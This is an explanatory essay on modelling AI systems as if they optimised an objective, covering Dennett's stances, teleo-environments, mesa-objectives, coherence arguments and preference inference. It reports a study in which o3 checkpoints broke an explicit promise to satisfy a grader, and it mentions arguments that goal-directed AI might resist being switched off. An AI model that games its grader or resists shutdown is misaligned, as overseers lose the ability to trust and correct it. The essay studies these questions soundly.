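# Modelling AI systems as if they optimised an objective, without attributing goals to them

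## What it means to behave as if optimising

An as-if optimisation model predicts what a system will do by treating it as though it were trying to maximise some quantity. Economists use such a model when they suppose that a firm sets whatever price brings it the most profit. AI researchers use one when they ask which goal would explain a program's choices. The modeller does not have to believe that the firm or the program has the goal. A firm whose managers have never drawn a cost curve can still charge something close to the profit-maximising price, and a program can make choices that fit a goal even if nothing in the program represents that goal.

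Language models now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Asking what such a system is trying to achieve is often the quickest way to predict what it will do next. Researchers disagree about whether these systems have goals in any fuller sense, but an as-if model lets them make the prediction without settling that question. The risk is that people then mistake a successful prediction for evidence about how the system works internally. Avoiding that mistake requires being clear about what someone who says "as if" is and isn't claiming.

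### The claim and the attribution behind it

The general form is "A behaves as if it were B". Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, distinguishes the claim that A does what B would do from the claim that A is B, which Lehtinen calls the underlying attribution. A person who says "as if" asserts only the first, because the second is false or makes no sense, or because the speaker would rather take no position on it.

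Lehtinen borrows a stock example that the economist Milton Friedman used to defend theories with unrealistic assumptions. An expert billiard player sends the balls along very nearly the paths that a physicist would calculate from the angles and the laws of motion. An observer can therefore predict the shots by supposing that the player knows the equations and solves them, even though the player does neither. It is true enough to say that the player shoots as if solving the equations, and quizzing the player on mechanics would not show how good the predictions are.

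A thermostat is a second example. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett shows how one might describe it in mental terms: it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room at 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. Anyone who reasons this way will correctly predict when the heating comes on. The prediction holds because an engineer built the device to keep the temperature steady, whether or not it wants anything.

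If A behaves as if it were B but is not B, the two must differ in some respect, so Lehtinen treats every as-if claim as relative to a purpose. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the heating stays off and the room goes cold. A device that wanted a warm room and understood what was happening would not let the room go cold. This difference doesn't matter for predicting the heating on an ordinary day.

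Lehtinen adds the stricter point that an as-if claim never explains by itself why A behaves as it does. The engineer's design explains the thermostat's behaviour, and long practice presumably explains the billiard player's. For firms, Friedman appealed to competition, which drives out those that stray too far from maximum profit. For an AI system, the obvious place to look for an explanation is its training.

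### Objective, policy and expected utility

An objective is the function that a system is modelled as maximising. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists call it a utility function. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying things out and receiving a numerical score, call it a reward function. For the thermostat, the objective could be minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 65, so that a room at 65 scores 0 and a room at 60 or 70 scores −5.

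A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. The thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on with probability 1 below 65 degrees and probability 0 above it. A billiard player's policy might be to attempt a certain shot four times out of five when the balls lie a certain way. A policy describes behaviour but not what produces it, so a person, a neural network and a printed table of instructions could all have the same policy.

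Most actions have uncertain results, so the modeller needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome it might bring, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

$$EU(a \mid s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose an easy shot scores 1 point and succeeds 90% of the time, a hard shot scores 3 points and succeeds 40% of the time, and a miss scores nothing. The easy shot has an expected utility of 0.9 and the hard shot 1.2, so a player who maximises expected points takes the hard one. A whole policy also has an expected utility, which is the score one should expect from following it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) ranks policies by this number. The strictest as-if optimisation model is the hypothesis that no available policy would have a higher expected utility than the system's own, while looser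 models allow for mistakes by the system.

None of these definitions requires calculation, so a player who takes the hard shot by feel has the same policy as one who calculates first.

### The intentional maximiser

An intentional maximiser is a system that represents an objective and chooses actions because it expects them to promote that objective. This involves calculation, or something like it. Something inside the system must stand for the objective, and the system must have expectations about what its actions would lead to. The objective and the expectations must together produce the choice, so that changing either could change what the system does.

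The dial of a thermostat arguably represents a target temperature, but an old-fashioned thermostat doesn't predict that the room will get warmer. Its metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. The billiard player wants to pot the ball and picks a shot because it looks likely to go in, which makes the player a fair case of an intentional maximiser, even without using the equations. An as-if description can therefore be right about a system's goal but wrong about its method, or wrong about both.

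Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew a similar line for AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. On their account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and its inputs and outputs are not enough to settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Their category is broader than the intentional maximiser in one respect, because it includes a learning algorithm that merely adjusts the numbers in a neural network to improve a score.

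The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference between behaviour and internal structure with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One chooses each move by looking ahead through the possible replies. The other looks up its move in a table that lists the right answer for every position. They play identically, so they have the same policy and the same as-if model fits both. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the program that looks ahead still plays perfectly, while the one that uses the table loses to almost anyone.

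The same essay also warns against using search as the test of having a goal. A program could search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, and few people would call that pursuing a goal. Many humans do pursue goals, although no fixed goal written into the brain determines their choices. The definition of an intentional maximiser excludes the letter-A program because its choice is not based on what it expects the action to bring about. The human case is harder because the definition is vague about how explicit a representation must be to count.

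### Three things that go by the name of "objective"

People who discuss AI systems use the word "objective" for three different things. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a system to score well on. The represented objective is one that the trained system itself represents and acts on. The as-if objective exists only in an observer's model of the system. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective, the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective, respectively.

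The paper's example is a program trained to find its way through mazes. The training objective is to reach a door, so the program gets a reward of 1 for reaching one and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The trained program may represent no objective and just follow habits that worked in training. If it does represent one, that objective could equally be "reach a door" or "reach something red", since both earn full reward in training. An observer who has seen only those mazes could choose either as the as-if objective, because both fit the program's behaviour. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program may head for the furniture, showing that it learned the wrong objective.

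Hubinger and colleagues also offer biological evolution as a loose analogy. Selection favours organisms that spread their genes. Plants have no aims and carry out routines produced by selection. Humans do have aims, but these seldom include making their genes more common.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a language model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about that grader. A reward-seeking model and a model that pursues what its developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers wanted, so observing more of the same behaviour cannot distinguish them.

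So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

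The test varies what the model believes and holds the task fixed, so it provides evidence about a represented objective that a record of ordinary behaviour could not have supplied. It still leaves open whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it as a means to something else, because the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers both.

### Dennett's stances and as-if agency

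The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account of how one can predict a system by its supposed goals without first deciding whether it has any. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a chess computer and wanting to know its next move. There are three ways to go about it:

- From the **physical stance**, one works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopelessly laborious for a computer, but it is the only stance from which one can foresee a breakdown.
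- From the **design stance**, one assumes that each part performs its function and follows the program through. The prediction fails if something breaks.
- From the **intentional stance**, one credits the machine with certain information and certain goals, works out the most rational move, and expects that move. The prediction fails if something breaks, and also if the design falls short of the best.

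The intentional stance is the riskiest of Dennett's three stances, but the only workable one against a strong chess program. Dennett observed that the best programs had already become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. He argued that the intentional stance is worth using when there is reason to assume a nearly optimal design and the other stances are impractical.

Dennett calls something an intentional system if one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he says explicitly that it need not really have them. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so the same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against a machine and the physical stance when repairing it. In a later formulation, which *Agents and Devices* (2018) quotes, he describes the intentional stance as treating an entity "as if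 it were a rational agent". He also held that the patterns one sees from this stance are real, which bears on whether such models explain anything.

Dennett left the idea informal. The cognitive scientist Simon McGregor set out to make it mathematical in *A more basic version of agency? As if!* (2016) and *The Bayesian stance* (2017), and called the subject "as-if agency". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) repeats the 2017 definition. Given a formal theory of rationality R and some cognitive parameters C, a system is an as-if agent with respect to (R, C) if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that are rational under R, given C.

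For the thermostat, R could be expected utility theory, and C could be the belief that the heating warms the room, together with a utility that peaks when the room is at 65 degrees. The thermostat qualifies as an agent with respect to that pair, but stops qualifying if someone holds a candle near it, because the candle warms the device much more than the room. If C instead assigns utility to the temperature of the device's own metal strip, the thermostat qualifies even with the candle. The definition therefore classifies a system as an agent only with respect to a particular pair of R and C, and a system may qualify under more than one pair.

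This relativity lets the programme avoid an old dispute about what counts as an agent. McGregor and colleagues note that Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI counts even simple feedback devices such as thermostats as agents, while the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas refused to, and they see the same disagreement in current disputes over language models. They take no position on whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. They argue that even a sceptic who is right about thermostats needs a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), considers only behaviour that an outsider could observe, without reference to internal states, and stresses that the interpretation is optional and usually not unique.

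### Kinds of as-if claim, and where the AI models fall

People make as-if claims for different reasons, and what would count against a claim depends on the reason for making it. Lehtinen distinguishes three kinds of as-if claim and splits one in two, giving four cases.

Some as-if claims are inaccurate but harmless. An economist may accept that people do not optimise but say that they behave "as if" they did, meaning only that the error does not affect the result about the market as a whole. The claim is then false even as a description of behaviour, so the economist needs to argue that the result would hold under a more accurate assumption.

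Other claims are accurate because they leave out only minor causes. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if in a vacuum, covering a distance of $\frac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$, but a feather does not, because air resistance slows it much more. In this case the truth of the attribution does matter, by degrees, since the claim becomes more accurate as the air gets thinner.

The billiard player example shows that a model can be accurate even though it ascribes to people a mental process they don't use. Lehtinen gives a fuller example, a computer model of strategic voting in which each voter receives a noisy numerical signal about how many people prefer one candidate to another and converts it into a probability using a formula that takes four pages to derive. No real voter does this, but Lehtinen argues that the model still captures what moves real voters, who weigh a candidate's chances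 against the strength of their own preferences and trust their information to varying degrees.

Finally, a speaker may take no position on what happens in the mind. Lehtinen puts Dennett's intentional stance in this category, including its application to thermostats, along with the economist Ken Binmore's statement that a person, Eve, chooses as though maximising expected utility. In the modern theory, a utility function gives $x$ a higher number than $y$ exactly when Eve prefers $x$ to $y$. The utility of $x$ is higher because she prefers it, so it would be wrong to say that she chose $x$ because of its higher utility. Binmore's claim is true if her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, whether or not she deliberates. She might weigh utilities carefully and still violate the conditions through arithmetic mistakes.

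The kind of as-if claim depends on how the speaker means it. Someone who says that a thermostat acts as if it wanted 65 degrees, while certain that thermostats want nothing, is making a false mental ascription. Dennett would use the same words without taking a position on whether the thermostat wants anything.

Lehtinen was writing about economics, but the scheme sorts the models that people apply to AI systems fairly well.

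| Model of an AI system | Attribution that the modeller does not assert | Kind of as-if claim |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a trained system from its training objective alone | Training reached the best possible score, and nothing else shaped the system | Accurate while ignoring minor causes, where it works |
| Describing a lookup table as if it worked out its moves | The table looks ahead | False mental ascription |
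| The imagined environments, or teleo-environments, through which McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs and a goal | The system has those beliefs and that goal | Non-committal |
| Maximum entropy models of choice, which assume as little as possible beyond a given level of success | The system aims at the objective and chooses partly at random | Non-committal |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, with which MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an objective predicts behaviour than chance does | The system has the objective as its goal | Non-committal |
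| Utility functions that researchers fit to a language model's choices | The model contains a stable utility function | Non-committal about the mind, but often inaccurate about behaviour |

The description in the table's first row fails for the mazes with blue doors, just as the law of falling bodies fails for a feather dropped in air. The table leaves out reward-seeking because when Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking, they mean that it does represent its grader. Rules for safety or legal liability that rely on a system's predictable conduct, without attributing intentions to it, would count as non-committal uses.

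Fitted utilities are the difficult case. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that these probabilities are exactly those of a chooser who adds a certain kind of random noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. The scores can therefore be treated as utilities, regardless of what, if anything, the program is thinking.

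To test whether those utilities amount to a stable preference, Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never took one that was worse on every count. But adding a clearly worse third option, or changing the order of the list, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) had already recommended treating such tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. A researcher who still uses a single utility function despite such results has moved from the non-committal kind of claim to the inaccurate but harmless kind, and has to show that the inaccuracy is harmless for the purpose at hand. It may well be harmless for predicting which of two quite different investments a model will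 choose, but not when the model is nearly indifferent, because a small shift in the strength of its preference can then reverse the choice.

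## Attributing goals and beliefs from behaviour, and why some attribution always fits

An observer who treats a system as an agent has to attribute beliefs to it as well as a goal. A man who walks past an open restaurant may not be hungry, or he may be hungry and think it is closed. His behaviour fits both accounts, so an observer must know what he wants before inferring what he believes. People who study animals can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, fight, flee or mate, and start from there. Nobody can do this with confidence for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that its goals (if it has any) and its beliefs are both uncertain.

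McGregor, timorl and Virgo built their framework for this harder case, in which the observer knows only how a system behaves. They ask which combinations of beliefs and goal the observer could attribute to the system without contradiction. Some combination always fits, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect agents from their behaviour.

### Teleo-environments and permissible attributions

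McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built, for a purpose the theorist may not know. At each step the robot receives one of a finite set of sensor readings and performs one of a finite set of actions, possibly at random. The theorist knows the robot's policy, which here gives the probability of each action after any possible history of readings and actions. This is far more than anyone could learn by watching the robot, because it includes what the robot would do in situations that never arise.

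Next, the theorist imagines an environment that takes in the robot's actions and gives out sensor readings. At each step, the environment also gives out a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the robot cannot observe. An environment combined with a success signal is called a teleo-environment.

The robot's supposed goal is to achieve success at least once. If $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $\varepsilon$ is the teleo-environment, write $S(\pi, \varepsilon)$ for the probability that this happens when the two interact for ever. The policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if no other policy has a better chance:

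$$S(\pi, \varepsilon) \ge S(\pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

When this condition holds, $\varepsilon$ is a permissible attribution. The theorist can then say that the robot behaves like a perfectly rational agent that believes it is in $\varepsilon$ and wants the success signal, and nothing the robot does contradicts this description.

Suppose the robot turns left at every junction. A theorist may attribute to it the belief that it is in a maze where only an unbroken series of left turns leads to a charging point, and the goal of reaching that point. The building where the robot actually operates may have no charging point, or no junctions. McGregor and colleagues leave this true environment out of their framework. In contrast, most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to recover a reward function from behaviour,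 take the environment as known and search only for the reward.

A policy usually has many permissible attributions, which McGregor and colleagues count as a strength of their framework. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise holds that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. An attribution in McGregor and colleagues' framework also doesn't specify the form in which the robot holds a belief. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the jar, so a teleo-environment cannot represent them as different beliefs.

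### Beliefs that assume success has not happened yet

If a theorist attributes beliefs to the robot, those beliefs should change sensibly when new readings arrive. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and statisticians use the term "filtering" for applying it repeatedly to a changing situation.

McGregor and colleagues prove that attributed beliefs can always change in this way. Suppose $\pi$ is optimal for $\varepsilon$, and the robot then goes through some sequence of actions and readings. The rest of its policy is optimal for the rest of the environment, provided that the theorist updates the environment on the actions, the readings and the assumption that success has not yet occurred. This assumption is peculiar because the robot has no evidence for it, and it may be false. McGregor and colleagues call the procedure value-laden filtering, because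 the goal affects how the beliefs change.

Their example shows why the assumption is needed. On the first step, an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise, it enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would be 90% sure of being in X, and it would choose A if it simply tried to succeed from that point on.

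Choosing A would be a mistake, because a second success adds no value. A leaves the overall probability of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1 if B is certain to work in Y. An optimal agent therefore behaves as if it were in Y, even though the other environment is more likely.

The theorist can also attribute quite different beliefs to the same agent by altering the imagined environment so that success occurs at most once. After a success, X continues to produce the same readings, but nothing the agent does there counts. An agent that believes this can update in the ordinary way, conclude that it is probably in X, and still choose B, because it has something to gain only in Y. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that this alteration never changes any policy's chance of success. So the theorist cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is certain of being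 in Y or thinks Y unlikely.

### Using the internal states as well

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker receives imperfect readings of a hidden state and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer knows every internal state of the machine and how each input changes it.

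An interpretation assigns to each machine state $m$ a belief $\psi(m)$, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and must meet two conditions. First, when an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief and the input. Second, the machine's output $\omega(m)$ in each state must be the best action given the belief $\psi(m)$, so $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the decision problem.

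In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If the machine is at 0.5 and receives input 1, it moves to 0.648. Updating a probability of 0.5 by Bayes' rule on the same evidence in the decision problem also gives 0.648. The match holds for every starting point and every input. The machine's output changes when its state passes 0.1188, where a known solution to the problem switches from one action to the other. If the machine had moved to 0.7 instead, its next output would have been the same, but the interpretation would have failed.

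This definition is therefore harder to satisfy than one based on behaviour alone. The beliefs need not be true, since the decision problem may be nothing like the machine's actual surroundings. The machine also never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and its interpretation together an agent. Their definition excludes any system that reasons only approximately, and they admit that knowing everything that happens inside a system is a strong assumption. McGregor and colleagues note that a system's internal states can be interpreted as consistent Bayesian beliefs under fairly weak conditions, and that such interpretations are not unique when they exist, so looking inside a system does not lead to a single answer either.

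### The absent-minded driver

So far, an optimal policy has had to do at least as well as every possible policy, including those that need unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues also allow comparison within a restricted class, such as the policies that a system with a small memory could follow. A policy can then be optimal within its class even if a policy outside the class does better.

They illustrate this with a version of a well-known puzzle from game theory. A driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to turn off at the second one, but has no memory and never knows how many exits have gone by. Such a driver can only continue with some fixed probability $p$ at every exit and turn off with probability $1 - p$. Reaching the goal means continuing once and then turning off, so the probability of success is

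$$p(1 - p)$$

A driver who always continues never turns off, and one who always turns off does so too early, so both always fail. The best choice is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which succeeds a quarter of the time. With memory, the driver could succeed every time without randomness.

Limited memory also stops the attributed beliefs from updating properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated environment is one in which they must turn off now. The best policy there, even for someone without a memory, is to turn off with certainty. The driver still turns off only half the time, so the updated attribution is no longer permissible. Value-laden filtering is guaranteed to work if the class of policies includes those that change behaviour once a particular history has occurred, which requires a memory.

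### A goal that fits any behaviour

McGregor and colleagues prove that, among policies with no limit on memory, every deterministic one (one that never acts at random) is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. They prove this by constructing the environment.

For any deterministic policy $\pi$, we can define an environment that produces a uniformly random sensor reading at every step. As long as the system has always acted as $\pi$ would, each step brings success with probability $\tfrac{3}{4}$. If the system deviates even once, it can never succeed again.

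A system that follows $\pi$ goes $n$ steps without success with probability $(\tfrac{1}{4})^n$. This shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy must, after some finite history, have a probability $q > 0$ of doing something that $\pi$ would not do. The shortest such history can occur without any success along the way, because every reading is possible and each step brings nothing with probability $\tfrac{1}{4}$. If the system then deviates, it will never succeed. The policy's chance of success is therefore below 1, and $\pi$ is the only policy that reaches 1. When the deviation comes on the first step, the chance of failure is at least $q/4$.

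This means attributing to the thermostat the beliefs that temperature readings are random and that switching the heating at any other moment would ruin everything.

Policies that act at random cannot be uniquely optimal in this way. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. It can still be jointly optimal. If the environment never gives success, for instance, all policies are equally good. The full result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution, and that the systems a teleo-environment can specify uniquely are exactly the deterministic ones. (Models that expect some randomness in choice have a version of the same problem.)

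McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent means being optimal for some beliefs and goal, every system is an agent, so an observer cannot use behaviour to test whether a particular system is one. More observation would not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy completely. A test such as the one in *Agents and Devices* has to start from a definition of which systems count as agents and which do not.

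The attribution constructed in the theorem's proof predicts nothing new, because writing down its environment requires already knowing everything the system will do. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent by the belief that it must act exactly as it does would ever be useful. But their framework has no way to rank one permissible attribution above another. They call such a ranking a crucial missing component, because Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and reasoning.

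### Theorems that start from preferences

Older theorems in decision theory also derive a utility function from a person's preferences, but they rule out some behaviour. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries, which give various prizes with stated probabilities. They required that a person be able to compare any two lotteries, and that someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefer L to N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. No prize can be infinitely better or worse than another. If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

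Real people break these conditions. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. One is between $1 million for certain and a gamble that gives $5 million with a probability of 10%, $1 million with 89% and nothing with 1%. The other is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Subtracting what the options have in common, the two choices require

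$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1$$

No utility function over the three prizes can satisfy both.

Leonard Savage's theory does not require stated probabilities. In it, people choose between acts whose results depend on facts they are unsure of, such as whether it will rain. If their preferences meet certain conditions, we can derive both how likely they think rain is and how much they value each result. These conditions can be tested too. For example, if two acts have the same result when it rains, changing that shared result must not affect the choice between them.

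Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage assume that the theorist already knows the person's preferences over a fixed set of options. McGregor and colleagues start with only behaviour, and they argue that it doesn't reveal preferences to someone who doesn't know the beliefs behind it. Two teleo-environments that specify the same policy can therefore differ greatly in character, whereas two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the same person differ only in scale.

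Even the classical conditions rule out no sequence of choices if every detail of the occasion can distinguish one option from another. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday. Her preferences seem to form a circle. But if tea on Monday and tea on Wednesday are different options, there is no circle and her choices are consistent.

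### The dispute over coherence in AI alignment

Researchers on AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about whether anything about advanced AI follows from these theorems. The argument that it does is based on the fact that incoherent preferences can be exploited. If the woman really did prefer the drinks in a circle, and would pay a penny for each swap, a trader could take her from tea to cocoa to coffee and back to tea, leaving her with the same drink and three pence less. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses. According to the argument, its preferences would therefore be coherent, it would maximise the expected value of some utility function, and it would pursue goals, perhaps by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off.

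Rohin Shah rejected the last step in December 2018, in a sequel to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a robot lies twitching on the floor, it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Nobody would say that the robot was pursuing a goal in the sense that worries people, so maximising some utility function does not imply being goal-directed. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called this argument technically sound but thought that it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' later survey of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

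Shah argued that anyone who expects people to build goal-directed AI needs a further premise about how people will build or train the systems, because that premise does not follow from the mathematics. Shah did not deny that people might build such systems.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that some utility function fits any behaviour, but thinks people draw too much from this. For Grace, coherence concerns the fit between an agent's behaviour and what goes on inside it. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two couples behave identically, but the second have a reason to change and will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, a twitching creature might have preferences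 that its twitching fails to serve. If it can notice this and adjust itself, it has a reason to do so, even if an outsider could invent a utility function that the twitching maximises.

Grace guessed that such adjustments would on the whole make systems more goal-directed, but did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system that has nothing like preferences to begin with may not face the pressure at all.

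Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this moves the difficulty to defining "preferences". If preferences are whatever the behaviour reveals, Shah's objection applies again. If they are something internal, nobody has given a satisfactory account of what they are. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points have some connection with real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to design a liver by maximising its health points would make little progress.

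In reply, Shah agreed that a system that already has goals in some weak sense may have reason to pursue them more consistently, but doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Other critics tried to justify that step by appealing to training. If developers train a system by grading its results, it will score badly when it wastes resources going in circles, so training should remove most such behaviour, even though the behaviour would maximise some utility function. This argument is reasonable, and it is stronger now that developers train language models to complete long tasks. But it relies on an assumption about what the training rewards, which is the kind of further premise Shah asked for.

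### Restricting what a goal may depend on

If the problem comes from utility functions that reward an exact sequence of movements, an obvious fix is to rule them out by requiring goals to concern only the state of the world, and not the system's own actions or the path that led to that state.

Restricting which goals are permitted does give the theory some content. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall once a minute forever, although it could stay in either, and its utility at each minute depends only on which room it is in. If one room is better, the robot should stay there. If the two are equally good, anything it does is equally good. So no permitted goal makes moving back and forth better than every alternative.

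However, the robot might be a night watchman whose job is to visit both rooms regularly, an ordinary goal that depends on where it has been. Humans have many goals of this kind, such as keeping a promise, and the rule would exclude all of them. The rule is also easy to evade. If the state of the world includes the time on the kitchen clock, the utility function can favour the kitchen in even minutes and the hall in odd ones, and pacing is uniquely optimal again. The restriction also rules nothing out if the observer can attribute any belief to the robot. A robot that prefers the kitchen would still pace if it believed that the kitchen floor gives way under anyone who stays there for two minutes.

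The solution therefore works only if somebody fixes the robot's beliefs and decides in advance which features of the world a goal may refer to, a choice that behaviour alone cannot settle. MacDermott and colleagues do this when they measure goal-directedness relative to outcomes the modeller chooses.

### Penalising complexity

Another approach allows any goal but prefers simple ones. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that "follow this particular policy" might not count as a goal because it is so odd and complicated. Describing a strong chess program as trying to win takes a few words, while describing it as wanting to make certain moves in certain positions seems to require listing them all.

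Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity alone cannot identify an agent's preferences if the agent may be irrational. They consider machines that learn what people want by observing them. Because people make mistakes, such a machine has to infer both the person's reward function $R$ and the planner $p$, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. The pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Like McGregor and colleagues, they assume that the observer already knows the full policy.

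Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because one can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever it receives. Consider a woman who smokes and keeps trying to give up. Most people would say that she wants to stop and that her willpower sometimes fails. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that would fit her behaviour equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of what she wants. This is the pair $(p_\pi, 0)$.
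- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever gives the most immediate reward. This is $(p_g, R_\pi)$, where $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner picks whatever gives the least immediate reward. This is $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward function. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only that description and a few extra lines, so all three are among the simplest pairs that fit, give or take a small constant.

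A similar trick reverses any interpretation. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, because the two minus signs cancel, and it is about as simple. If the sensible account is that the woman wants to be healthy but is weak-willed, an account that is about as simple is that she wants to be ill and her planner gets everything backwards. A machine that acted on the wrong account could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever such a machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

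These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol, and simplicity would then favour that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as choosing the largest of several numbers. They also conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the degenerate ones, arguing that a sensible pair must contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would also contain judgements on which people disagree. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied Allais's choices, they found that people differed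 over which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because reversing the signs is enough to make that case.

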